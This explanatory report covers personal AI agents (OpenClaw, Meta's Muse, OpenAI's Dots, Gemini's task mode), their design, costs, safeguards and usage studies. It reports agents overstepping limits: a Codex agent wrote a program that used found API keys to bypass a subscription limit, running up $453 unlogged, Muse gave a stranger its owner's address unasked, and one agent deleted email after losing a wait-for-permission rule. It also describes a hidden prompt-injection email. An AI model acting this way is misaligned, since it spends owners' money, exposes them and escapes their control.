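# Personal AI agents: what people use them for, and the risks of agents that are cheap and never stop

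## What a personal AI agent is, how it keeps running and what it costs

A personal AI agent is a program that takes actions for one person through apps, websites, email or the phone. It might book a flight, return a pair of shoes or move a dental appointment. A language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) picks each action, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. The agent's owner is the person it acts for. The recipient is the business, public body or person it contacts. A third party is anyone else the action affects. When an agent moves a dental appointment, the dental practice is the recipient, and another patient who wanted the same slot is a third party.

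A chatbot can run on the same model as an agent, but someone who asks a chatbot for a letter of complaint still has to send the letter and deal with the reply. An agent can do both. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa do act, but only on a fixed range of commands. By contrast, an agent given a goal breaks it into steps and finds or installs the tools it needs, according to Deni Ellis Béchard's *OpenClaw* (Scientific American, 2026). The nearest comparison is a capable human assistant, who works the same way but charges for their time, goes home at night and is personally accountable for what they do.

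OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own computers, is a convenient example because its code and documentation are public. It has no language model of its own, so the owner connects it to one, such as Claude, from the AI company Anthropic, or a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The owner also connects it to a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram and gives it work by sending messages there. The project lists checking inboxes, coordinating calendars and automating recurring tasks among its uses.

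These products are recent. OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser on its owner's behalf, in January 2025 and merged it into a broader product, ChatGPT agent, that July. Both ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. On 24 November 2025 the developer Peter Steinberger saved the first version of Warelay, a small tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) traced its later names through the project's files: Clawdis, Clawdbot, Moltbot and, from 30 January 2026, OpenClaw. Anthropic had objected that "Clawdbot" sounded too much like "Claude". In February Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would pass to an independent foundation, which opened in July. By then Microsoft had built Scout, an agent for businesses, on OpenClaw's code. Agents for the general public, such as Muse, Dots and Gemini,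 also appeared in 2026.

OpenClaw spread very fast. On GitHub, where programmers share code, users can mark a project with a star. OpenClaw had 196,000 stars by mid-February 2026, 359,000 in April according to its own GitHub page, and 394,500 around June according to Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw*, a page that tracks the project's popularity. It is the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history, according to *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026). But a star works more like a bookmark, so these counts don't show how many people use OpenClaw. The OpenClaw foundation also reported 4.5 million new agents a week in July, but one person can start several agents and abandon them, so that figure gives no firm number of regular owners either.

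### One errand, step by step

Suppose an owner writes in WhatsApp, "Can you move my dentist appointment to next week, after four?" The Gateway, a part of OpenClaw that stays running on the owner's computer, receives the message and passes it to the model with some stored notes about the owner, instructions on how to behave and a list of tools. Willison asked his copy what tools it had. It could read, write and edit files, run commands on the computer, search the web, fetch a page, and operate a browser by opening pages, taking screenshots and clicking.

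Before it replies to the owner, the model outputs a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a command to search the owner's email for the dentist's name. OpenClaw runs the command and adds the result to the text it sends the model next. If the search finds a confirmation email with a link for changing the appointment, the model calls the browser tool with that link. OpenClaw opens the page and returns its contents, and the model picks Wednesday at half past four. Depending on the settings, OpenClaw may ask the owner for permission before the browser tool clicks on that time. After the click, OpenClaw sends the page back to the model, because the click may have led to an error message. If the page shows the new time, the model calls a tool to change the calendar entry and then tells the owner that the appointment has been moved.

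The agent uses the same loop of request, action and result for any errand, so nobody had to program the steps for dental appointments. It can also work around obstacles. When Béchard forwarded some voice memos to his agent and asked for transcripts, it downloaded and installed transcription software and saved the text to his desktop. He then told it to set up whatever it needed to make telephone calls and to call him when it was ready. Before he had finished his article, his phone rang, and a slightly robotic voice was on the line. Most of the appeal is that an owner can ask for a result and let the model decide how to get it. This also leaves the agent's permission loosely defined, because an owner who asks for an earlier appointment has not said which ways of getting one are acceptable.

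### What makes an agent persistent

Operator normally did one task per request. A persistent agent keeps its memory between tasks and continues working, or starts on its own, without a new request. *The lobster in the machine*, from the UN University's computing centre, describes the defining feature of the current generation of AI as a system that acts on standing instructions and runs without being prompted.

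A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the software has to send it everything again each time. OpenClaw keeps this memory in plain text files that the owner can open and edit. One file holds stable facts about the owner, such as preferences and relationships. Another holds long-term decisions, and a dated file holds each day's notes. The program loads the two long-term files at the start of every session, and also loads today's and yesterday's notes when the owner starts afresh. Anything not saved to a file is lost when the session ends.

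Standing instructions are also stored text, which the model reads each time it runs. They set the agent's role, character and limits. During set-up, OpenClaw prompted Béchard for a name, a personality and a "vibe". He chose "Cy", "AI assistant" and "sharp and efficient", and those words were included with every task he gave it.

A persistent agent differs from a chatbot with a good memory mainly in its scheduled wake-up, a timer or event that starts the agent without the owner. OpenClaw calls its timer the heartbeat. According to *Heartbeat*, a page of the project's documentation, it goes off every 30 minutes by default, day and night, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. Each time, the program tells the model to read a checklist file if there is one, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention. The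 program discards the code word so that the owner doesn't get a stream of empty messages. A checklist can be as short as "anything urgent in inboxes?", and it can set a separate interval for each job, such as every half hour for email and every two hours for the calendar.

By default, the program skips the wake-up if the checklist file exists but is empty. If the file is missing, the wake-up goes ahead and the model decides what to do. Heartbeat runs take place even if the owner hasn't picked a destination for their messages, but no messages reach a chat app. An owner can also tell the agent to rewrite the checklist whenever it goes stale, so that the agent writes part of its own standing instructions for the next wake-up. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a safeguard in Hermes Agent, a similar program. The wake-up request includes a line telling the agent to stop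 when nothing meaningful has changed, so that it does not invent work.

An agent can't run scheduled tasks on a laptop that is asleep. When Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its agent for office work, in February 2026, they ran only while the owner's computer was awake and the app was open. Many OpenClaw owners therefore keep a separate small computer, often Apple's Mac mini, on all the time, and others rent a cloud server. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy bought a Mac mini for this purpose and said the shop's staff told him that the machines were "selling like hotcakes" and that everyone there was confused. Karpathy called agents like OpenClaw "Claws", and Willison thinks the word is becoming the general name for agents that run on personal hardware, take instructions through chat apps and can schedule their own tasks.

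### Compaction, approval prompts and prompt injection

A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window has to hold everything relevant to the agent's next step, including its standing instructions, the conversation so far, and every email and web page it has opened. The details of a dental appointment fit easily, but a full inbox may be too long.

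When a session comes close to the limit, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary and keeps the recent messages word for word, a process called compaction. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the full conversation stays on the computer's disk, and only the text sent to the model next time gets shorter. The program also reminds the agent to save important notes to its memory files first. The summary still leaves things out, and the owner does not choose which, so a rule given only in the chat can be lost. In February 2026, one owner's order to wait for permission was lost during compaction, and the agent went on to delete the owner's email.

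An approval prompt, which asks the owner to allow an action before the agent takes it, is more reliable. If the software enforces the prompt, the action waits for a yes no matter what has dropped out of the model's context window. But prompts take up the owner's attention. An agent that needs approval at three in the morning has to wait until the owner wakes up, and approving every click of a dental booking can take as much effort as making the booking. Owners are therefore tempted to switch the prompts off. When Willison tried controlling Anthropic's coding agent from a phone, it asked him to approve every new action. He had started it with an option named "dangerously-skip-permissions", but this appeared to have no effect.

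The last of these problems comes from the text that an agent reads. A model receives both its owner's request and the dentist's web page as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text in an email or web page that the model takes for an instruction. An email might contain, in white letters on a white background, an order to forward the owner's last ten messages to a stranger. A chatbot with no access to the mailbox could do little with such an order. An agent that opens the inbox every half hour can forward the messages, and it gives the stranger 48 chances a day. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist whom Béchard quotes, argued that this exposure is built in, since an agent is worth having only if it can read files, use passwords and contact outside services. Béchard's advice was to treat the agent like a new employee, with minimal permissions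 and close supervision. That is sensible, but people who buy a Mac mini and leave it running are trying to avoid close supervision.

### What a day of wake-ups costs

OpenClaw is free, but the owner pays for a computer and the use of a model. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) explains that since version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, set-up begins with whatever model access the owner already has. That may be a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, a model that runs on the owner's own machine, or an API key, a kind of password that lets a program use a company's model and be billed for each token. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic charged $20 a month for standard subscriptions and between $100 and $200 for plans with higher limits. An owner who already subscribes may run a light agent on that plan at no extra charge, up to its usage limit.

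With an API key, the bill depends on the model and how much text it has to read. Willison (2026) listed current prices in November. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, two small models, each cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, costs $4 per million read and $20 per million written. The sums below use these prices and assume that a wake-up is one call to the model with a 200-token reply. The model reads 100,000 tokens if the call includes the whole of a long conversation, and 5,000 if it starts fresh with only the checklist. The errand is assumed to take 15 calls, with an average of 30,000 tokens read per call and 10,000 written in total.

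| | Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 wake-ups with the whole conversation | $0.48 | $19.39 |
| 48 wake-ups with a fresh start | $0.03 | $1.15 |
| One errand | $0.05 | $2.00 |

These figures are rough. An agent that opens the inbox at each wake-up needs at least a second call, which raises the cost. Discounts for text the model has recently processed lower it, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon charges a twentieth of its normal reading price for such text. The range matters more than any single figure. The same number of wake-ups costs from less than a dollar to about $580 a month, quite possibly with the same results, because most of the money pays for rereading old conversation. OpenClaw sends the whole conversation by default. Two settings reduce the cost, one that starts a fresh session and one that includes only the checklist, but the owner has to know about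 them.

An agent's cost advantage over a human assistant is larger for repeated checking than for a single errand. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which is far less than an experienced assistant earns, a ten-minute call to the dentist would cost $1.21. That is less than the errand costs on Opus 5.5 and about 24 times what it costs on a small model. At an assumed $30 an hour, the call would cost $5, which is more than the agent costs on either model. By default, an agent also checks an inbox every half hour, or 48 times a day. At five minutes a check, a person would need four hours, spread over the day and night, and would cost $29 a day even at the minimum wage. A small model does the same checks for between 3 and 48 cents a day under the assumptions above, or perhaps double that with the extra calls. Paying a person to check that often just in case would be absurd for almost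 anyone.

### Surprise bills and budget caps

Running an agent gets expensive when it does a lot of work over a long period. The clearest examples so far are coding agents, which write and run software. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, which Willison (2026) thought was rational. A private owner, who has no finance department to notice the spending and set a limit, may find out only after the money is gone.

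The post *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, on OpenAI's user forum, describes what happened to one user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in July 2026. The user had given Codex a goal like "keep going until done" and had left API keys in a file it could read. When the session reached the subscription's limit, the agent wrote a small program that used those keys to continue at metered prices. In one day the program made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost roughly $453. The account automatically added credit from the user's card three times. Codex's own log didn't record the requests because the separate program made them, and the user discovered them on the billing page. The bill for July came to $812.47, although the user had set a spending limit of $600.

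This is one user's account, and the agent was writing software. But a personal agent can also have an open-ended goal and access to files with passwords in them, and OpenClaw can also run commands and start other programs. Each request in the July case cost about 24 cents, so no single request would have looked alarming.

In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, published on 3 October, Willison (2026) argued that services that charge by usage should cut customers off at a set monthly sum unless they have ticked a box to remove the cap. An email warning is not enough, because it may arrive at midnight and the program will keep spending until the owner wakes up. He said that personal agents and coding agents make caps more urgent, since both make it easy to start things that cost money. A hard cap can take down a business's website in the middle of a busy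 month, but Willison expects that most businesses, like most individuals, would rather have the errors than a surprise bill of $10,000. The case for a cap is even easier to make for a private owner, since having a dental appointment wait until the first of the month is less of a problem than being charged $453 in a day.

Google Cloud introduced spending caps in July 2026. Amazon's cloud business followed in September with a monthly limit that pauses a project when its spending reaches the cap, at first for a limited number of customers. Neither cap covers what an agent buys in shops with its owner's card. To limit those purchases, a friend of Béchard's planned at the start of the year to give his agent a prepaid card with $100 on it.

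## Agents sold to the general public: Muse, Dots and Gemini

An owner of OpenClaw has to supply a computer, connect a model and choose the settings. In the autumn of 2026 three large companies began offering personal agents that need almost no set-up, because the companies run both the computer and the model. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released Muse in the US on 8 September. OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. On 17 November Google made the task mode of Gemini, its AI assistant, free in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India.

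Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects the free tier to be enough for the vast majority of people. Dots started on OpenAI's Pro plans, which cost $100 to $500 a month, and on a plan for businesses. OpenAI extended it to the $20 Plus plan on 2 December, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026), and opened it to the UK and the EU at about the same time. Gemini's task mode began in May as a paid product, Gemini Spark, and Google renamed it in October, as Steele explains in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (2026). It cost $19.99 a month before November, according to Rijo's *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (2026).

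Owners of these agents don't pay for each token, so they can't get a surprise bill for model use. The companies limit usage instead, and an extra task within those limits costs the owner nothing. Google, for example, allows 15 tasks at a time and skips a scheduled job if 15 are already running.

### What the companies say their agents can do

Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president who announced the free version in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026), gave several examples from his own household. In one, he asked Gemini to call the two nearest car dealerships and book an early Friday service for the family's Honda. Gemini looked up the dealerships, called both at once and waited on hold. The appointment was in his calendar less than five minutes after his request, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). A human assistant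 would have had to make the calls one after the other. If someone at the other dealership answered, they may have spent time on a call that didn't lead to a booking.

Gemini told the dealership straight away that it was an AI. Businesses can opt out of its calls, which are available in all but five US states. Woodward also asked about a surprise electricity bill of $389. Gemini compared it with earlier bills and found that the heat pump was switching on around four in the afternoon, when power was most expensive. When he wanted a phone charger, Gemini asked what wattage and colour he needed, found a $10 discount code and paid through Google Pay.

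Meta makes bigger promises for Muse. Its launch page, *Introducing Muse*, describes an agent that can book travel, fill in forms, sell a car for more money and negotiate a lower bill. Owners message it in its own app or WhatsApp. It keeps working after they close the app and makes unprompted suggestions, such as a dinner party menu that suits the guests' diets.

OpenAI calls a single agent a dot. Each owner's dot has a cloud computer and a browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he approved, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). A chatbot can't give this kind of help, because the owner would have to remember the invoice to ask about it. In October OpenAI began letting some US owners text their dots, which also text them first when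 there is news. All these examples come from the companies, which naturally picked errands that went well.

### Muse's separate computer and Sentinel

Muse gives each owner a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which is software that behaves like a separate computer but shares hardware with others. It holds the agent, a browser that the owner can watch, and the owner's data, and Meta says that no other person's agent can reach it. Muse starts with an empty machine and the owner decides which accounts to connect, whereas an OpenClaw agent on a family laptop may be able to open whatever else is on that laptop.

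To move a dental appointment, Muse might read the practice's confirmation email and write a reply. A second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, including that reply. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta isolates it at the system level. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, which cites a post by the Meta vice-president Tarek Sheasha, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises the action. It then allows the email, blocks it or asks the owner.

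Owners can let Muse read email but not send it, or grant access for one task, one transaction or a fixed period. Meta executives told Axios that they didn't want Muse to ask about every action, because people who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. Muse therefore takes low-risk actions that the owner has already authorised without asking again, and asks before taking more sensitive ones.

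This arrangement is a sensible defence against prompt injection. If hidden instructions on a web page cause Muse to try to forward the owner's emails to a stranger, Sentinel can still block it. But the protection probably weakens as the owner grants more permissions. Someone who lets Muse answer all email without asking has approved every reply in advance, and a harmful reply can look much like a useful one. In tests before the launch, prompt injection occasionally got past the guardrails, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi.

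Meta also keeps passwords and card numbers in encrypted storage, hidden from Muse. The agent works with surrogate tokens instead, which let it use an account without seeing the password. A malicious web page therefore can't get Muse to reveal those passwords, but it could still try to make Muse do something harmful in an account where the agent is already signed in.

For purchases, Muse can use Link, a payment service from Stripe that creates a single-use card number, so a thief can't reuse the number if a shop leaks it. Link also covers lost or damaged goods, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing is a harder legal question. Muse also keeps a log of everything it has done and plans to do. The log helps an owner work out how a mistake happened, but it helps prevent one only if the owner reads the plan before Muse acts on it.

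None of this stops Meta itself from seeing the data. By default Meta can use the requests people send to its models, though owners can opt out of having their interactions used for training. Meta also promises to keep conversations out of its advertising systems. The Next Web, in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, points out that this is a policy Meta could revoke and that nothing in the system enforces it. Meta planned to release a confidential version by the end of 2026, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key only the owner holds.

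### When each agent has to ask

All three agents can work while the owner is away, but they have different rules for asking permission. The comparison below draws on Meta's launch page, TechSpot's account of OpenAI's rules, and a Google help page from August, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. The November version of Gemini added the spending cap.

| | Muse | Dots | Gemini's task mode |
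|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted work | Makes suggestions and continues with long tasks | Does background research with read-only tools | Runs jobs at a set time or after a set event |
| Messages | Asks before sending an email, unless the owner has already allowed it | Needs a separate check after unprompted research | Asks before sending |
| Purchases | Asks first | Asks first | Asks first, and the owner can set a hard spending cap |
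| Passwords | Uses stored ones without seeing them | Leaves password changes to the owner | Uses saved ones with permission, or hands over the browser |

While a Dots agent is doing unprompted research, it has no tool for sending a message, changing a connected app or controlling a browser. If it misreads an email or is misled by a planted instruction at that stage, it can reach a wrong conclusion but can't act on it. Any follow-up has to pass a separate check. OpenClaw's heartbeat has no such restriction by default, so the model can use the same tools unprompted as it can during a conversation.

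Gemini's spending cap limits the owner's loss even if they tap "yes" on an approval prompt without reading it, in which case the prompt gives no protection. With a $200 cap, Gemini could still buy the wrong coat for $180. A cap also doesn't prevent mistakes that cost no money, such as sending a private document to the wrong person.

Gemini can also use the web in two ways. It can work in the owner's Chrome browser, where it can open every site the owner is signed in to, but the computer has to stay awake. Or it can use a remote browser on another computer, which keeps going after the owner shuts the laptop but stops when a site asks for a sign-in. Pressing "Stop" in Chrome's side panel ends only the browsing in Chrome. Gemini then looks for another way to continue the task, and may switch to the remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the owner has to press a separate stop button in the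 box where they type requests, so someone in a hurry to stop a purchase could easily press the wrong one.

In the August help page, Google calls the agent experimental and says these safeguards offer no guarantee. It describes the owner's active supervision as the most important defence, and advises against scheduling sensitive tasks because an owner who is offline may be unable to stop a mistake.

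### What owners and reviewers found

In the best documented failure so far, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, listed a second-hand keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September and let Muse deal with the buyers as an experiment. Within a day, a buyer came to his house late at night. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Muse had agreed to a sale and given the buyer Robb's home address without telling Robb. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb and the buyer later made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

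Muse is supposed to check with its owner before sensitive actions, and giving a home address to a stranger is surely one of those. Meta has not explained why Muse didn't check with Robb. One plausible reason is that he had put it in charge of the sale, so it treated each message to a buyer as part of a job he had already authorised. Arranging a pickup normally involves giving an address. A human assistant would probably have called Robb first, and would certainly have known that he wasn't waiting at the door. The mistake also inconvenienced the buyer, who had made a trip at night for a deal that Robb knew nothing about.

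TechRadar reviewers came to very different conclusions about Muse. One article, *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, accused the agent of looking through a writer's texts without consent and then misdescribing what it was doing. Another, *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, concluded that personal agents would probably change the world. Both can be right, because an agent that knows a lot about its owner is more useful and can also do more damage. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that using an agent is like handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", and that the risk depends on what the agent is given access to.

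John Voorhees, who writes for the Apple news site MacStories, used a dot for several days after the launch and named it Puck. In *OpenAI's Dots* (2026), he praised the way it asked for access. Puck started with only its own cloud computer and requested each new tool when a task called for it. The requests felt natural to him and didn't become annoying, and he used Puck more and more.

His complaints were mostly practical. Each person could have only one dot, so all his projects ran together in one long conversation that he couldn't search. He moved bigger jobs into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to keep the conversation manageable. The dot could also connect to only one Mac at a time, and he had to grant permission from that Mac, which was awkward when he was working in a café and the machine was at home. OpenAI told him it planned to allow several dots per person. Voorhees suspected the one-dot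 limit was more about saving server capacity than about principle.

Some companies don't want these agents using their services. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent had failed to identify itself properly, and was working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. The restaurant booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

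After employees raised privacy concerns, Meta ended an internal experiment in which human contractors handled phone calls for Muse, TechSpot reported. One contractor had made a racist remark during a call. People who have an AI agent handle a call may not expect a human contractor to hear about their medical appointments or unpaid bills.

### Security experts and the missing tests

Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News that he doesn't trust Muse, Dots or any other agent on the market with his email, bank details or health records, though he would love to give a personal agent his administrative work (*Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, 2026). His reasons are that someone could take advantage of the agent, or that it could go beyond what its owner told it to do. Kovetz thinks the companies rushed their products out without enough security, and he advises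 people to be careful about what they share.

This is an expert's judgement rather than a test result, but both of his worries have some support. In September the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse on Mac computers. *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that an attacker could use it to redirect what the owner said to Muse, insert instructions and get at information that Muse had permission to see. The attacker first needed access to the Mac, so the flaw alone did not let anyone break into Muse accounts remotely. But an attacker with that access could reach the accounts the owner had connected to Muse. Meta had neither commented nor released a fix by 22 September, according to Fadilpašić's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (2026).

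OpenAI launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra. The day before, it had held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over behaviour its researchers had found in testing. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the newer model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised actions. Persistence also makes an always-on agent worth paying for, so OpenAI can't solve the problem simply by building a model that gives up sooner.

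The public still depends almost entirely on the companies' word that the safeguards work. OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that it and outside security firms tested the texting service extensively by trying to break into it, but it gives no results there. Wardle studied Muse on the Mac but did not determine how well Sentinel judges the actions that Muse proposes. No outside group has published tests of how often Sentinel stops a planted instruction, whether a dot's background research always stays read-only, or whether Gemini's spending cap holds when several purchases go through at once.

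Such numbers matter because even a small failure rate can mean many successful attacks when an agent has many users. The report on Muse's pre-launch tests uses the word "occasionally", which could mean one attempt in ten or one in ten thousand. If a million owners each received one malicious email a day, even the lower rate would let through 100 attacks daily. Outsiders could measure the rate without seeing Meta's code by opening test accounts, planting malicious instructions in the mailboxes and counting how many the agent followed.

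## What people use agents for: the Comet study and later evidence

The companies' own examples are a poor guide to what owners ask agents to do every day. The first large study of everyday use covers Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, which the AI search company Perplexity released in July 2025. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of requests to the agent were for productivity or learning, such as editing a document or working through an online course. Shopping made up 10% and travel 7%.

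### How the study counted requests

The Comet study used records of hundreds of millions of queries that millions of people typed on desktop computers between 9 July and 22 October 2025, including ordinary questions that Comet answered without taking any action. The findings on what people used the agent for come from a smaller set of records, covering every agent request from 100,000 randomly chosen people who had used the agent at least once.

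A request counted only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another app, such as email or a calendar. A web search alone did not count. This keeps most chatbot answers out of the figures, but not all, because Comet starts the agent when a program predicts that a request calls for it, and the program is sometimes wrong. In Perplexity's tests of browser requests, about one in ten of those the program picked out didn't need an agent, and it missed about one in ten of those that did. The study also excluded the rare requests that set off more than one of the actions it counted, so an errand like moving a dental appointment, which can involve both the mailbox and the browser, might not appear at all.

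The Comet study grouped a sample of requests by meaning, named the groups, and then split and merged them by hand. This produced six topics, each with subtopics, and 90 tasks. A classifier gave each request one topic, one subtopic and one or more tasks. For example, a request to unsubscribe from frequent promotional emails went under productivity, then email, with "search" and "unsubscribe" as its tasks. On 1,000 hand-labelled requests, the classifier matched the human labels for topic 89% of the time and for subtopic 83% of the time. The human labellers had disagreed with one another on 370 of these requests. A difference of one percentage point between two subtopics therefore means very little.

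| Topic | Share of agent requests | Largest subtopics |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 36.2% | Documents and forms 7.8%, online accounts 7.4%, email 5.7% |
| Learning | 20.8% | Courses 12.9%, research 7.9% |
| Media | 15.8% | Social media and messages 6.7%, videos 3.2%, games 3.1% |
| Shopping | 10.0% | Goods 8.9%, services 1.0% |
| Jobs | 7.1% | Professional networking 3.6%, applications 3.5% |
| Travel | 6.7% | Flights and transport 2.7%, lodging 1.8%, trip plans 1.7% |
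| Other | 3.4% | |

The most common task was help with course exercises on sites such as Coursera and Canvas, at 9.4% of all requests. This category doesn't distinguish explaining a question from filling in the answer. Personal use accounted for 55% of requests, work for 30% and education for 16%. Within personal use, shopping for goods was the largest subtopic, at 15.6%.

### Searching, booking and buying

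People mostly used the agent to look for things and rarely asked it to pay for them. A request could include several tasks, so the shares below overlap.

| Subtopic | Requests that included a search | Requests that included a booking or purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | 93.4% | 9.5% |
| Lodging | 92.9% | 5.5% |
| Restaurants | 73.8% | 25.0% |
| Services | 54.5% | 20.2% |
| Goods | 71.9% | Under 5% |

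Bookings of flights, lodging and restaurants made up about 0.45% of all agent requests. People asked the agent to play online games about five times as often.

The low figure seems more likely to come from people keeping the last step for themselves than from failed attempts or approval prompts. About a fifth of the requests about goods had the agent put something in the shopping cart, but far fewer had it check out. Restaurants fit this explanation too, since a table usually costs nothing to reserve and little to cancel. A booking that fell through would still count, because the classifier worked from what the person asked for. As for approval prompts, Comet carried on by itself once a user had started it, whereas ChatGPT agent stopped for permission before sensitive steps, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents' safety features.

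Still, booking may be more common than one in 220 suggests. Most people book only a few flights a year, and they search many times for each one, with or without an agent. If someone made 200 requests a year and two were to book flights, they would be relying on the agent for much of their travel, yet flight bookings would be only 1% of their requests. The study doesn't report how many people ever booked a trip through the agent, which would be the more useful number.

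### Who the users were and how their use changed

In July, Comet was open only to $200-a-month subscribers and some people from a waiting list. Subscribers to the $20 plan followed in August, university students in September and everyone else on 2 October. People who had access before October were about a third of users but made two-thirds of the agent requests. According to Yang and colleagues, the average user from the July group made nine times as many requests as the average user from the October group. The July group also had five times as long to make them, so the gap per week was probably closer to two to one.

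People in digital technology were the largest occupational group, at 28% of agent users, and students made up 12%. When Perplexity surveyed some early users in November 2025, the typical respondent was a man aged 35 or older with a full-time job in the technology industry. Use per head was also much higher in richer countries. Some of the travel requests were probably for work, since travel made up 35% of requests from people in hospitality and tourism.

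The Comet study compared each person's first agent request with all their requests. Travel and media made up a larger share of first requests, while productivity, learning and job-hunting made up a larger share overall. Shopping's share stayed about the same. Perhaps people first tried the agent on a flight search, because that is the standard demonstration, and then found it more useful for coursework and documents. But the study lasted only 15 weeks, and Perplexity was promoting Comet on campuses just as the autumn term began. The study warns against reading much into the trend.

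Perplexity supplied the data and employed five of the six authors (the other, Jeremy Yang, is at Harvard), and the paper withholds the exact numbers of users and requests. Perplexity's commercial interest is a reason for caution, although a company trying to flatter its product probably wouldn't have chosen to report uses such as homework and online chess. The bigger problem is that the study counts requests without showing whether the agent completed them. It leaves performance and common failures for later research.

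The study also can't show what people do with a persistent agent, because Comet's assistant acted only on request and the data ended a month before the first version of OpenClaw. The OpenClaw foundation's count of new agents doesn't include what they were for. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026), a study of 177,000 software tools built for agents, still found little evidence about how common action-taking agents are.

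### Growth among people who don't write software

The best usage figures from 2026 concern Codex, which OpenAI built for programmers and now also sells for office work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of weekly Codex users more than quintupled between 1 January and 1 June. Non-programmers were the fastest-growing group. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 137 times as many of them used Codex on personal accounts in early June 2026 as in August 2025.

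The 137-fold increase started from almost nothing. Codex was first released as a command-line tool, and the desktop apps and free access came later. Even after that growth, fewer than 1% of people who used ChatGPT or Codex on a personal account had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% on business accounts. Most of the newcomers were doing office work. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put knowledge workers at about 20% of more than 5 million weekly users and listed reports and spreadsheets among their main uses.

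Few people used Codex mainly for personal errands. Johnston and colleagues labeled each Codex user by what they asked about most often. Among those on personal accounts, the label was household administration for 0.7% and a personal topic of any kind, including hobbies and personal finance, for about 8%. If fewer than 1% of individual users had Codex, then fewer than 7 in 100,000 of them used it mainly to run a household. These labels undercount household use, because a programmer who occasionally has Codex sort out a bill still counts as a programmer. The figures also predate Muse and Dots, which are aimed at these errands.

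They also found that people were giving Codex longer jobs, which may matter more for personal agents. In December 2025, 35.4% of individual Codex users gave it at least one job that would have taken an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. A language model estimated those times, so they are rough, but the change is large enough that people seem to have grown used to handing over bigger jobs. Few users kept an agent busy around the clock, and the median user outside OpenAI ran Codex only now and then during the day.

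As The Next Web pointed out, every statistic in the paper comes from OpenAI, which profits from the product. All six authors list the company as an affiliation. In the same month, Perplexity's researchers published a follow-up, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), on a more autonomous product called Computer. When given matching tasks, Computer did more of the work than Perplexity's search tool, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it. But that study is also about knowledge work, so it adds little on groceries or refunds.

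### Which powers people say they would hand over

Survey results differ greatly from the usage records. PYMNTS Intelligence, a firm that studies payments and shopping, surveyed 2,299 US adults in November and December 2025 for *From Assistive to Agentic AI* (2026). The survey described an assistant that would watch for things that needed doing and then do them. Of the respondents, 71% were at least somewhat interested in having such an assistant manage their health and wellness, 70% their travel planning, 69% their grocery shopping and 66% their bills. School and parenting tasks came last, at 54%.

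People can easily say they are "somewhat interested" in a product that costs them nothing and has not yet made a mistake. The survey also counts people, whereas the Comet study counts requests, so 70% interest in travel planning doesn't contradict one booking in 220 requests. That level of interest does suggest that demand isn't the main obstacle. The respondents wanted to be able to approve an action beforehand, undo it afterwards or call in a human.

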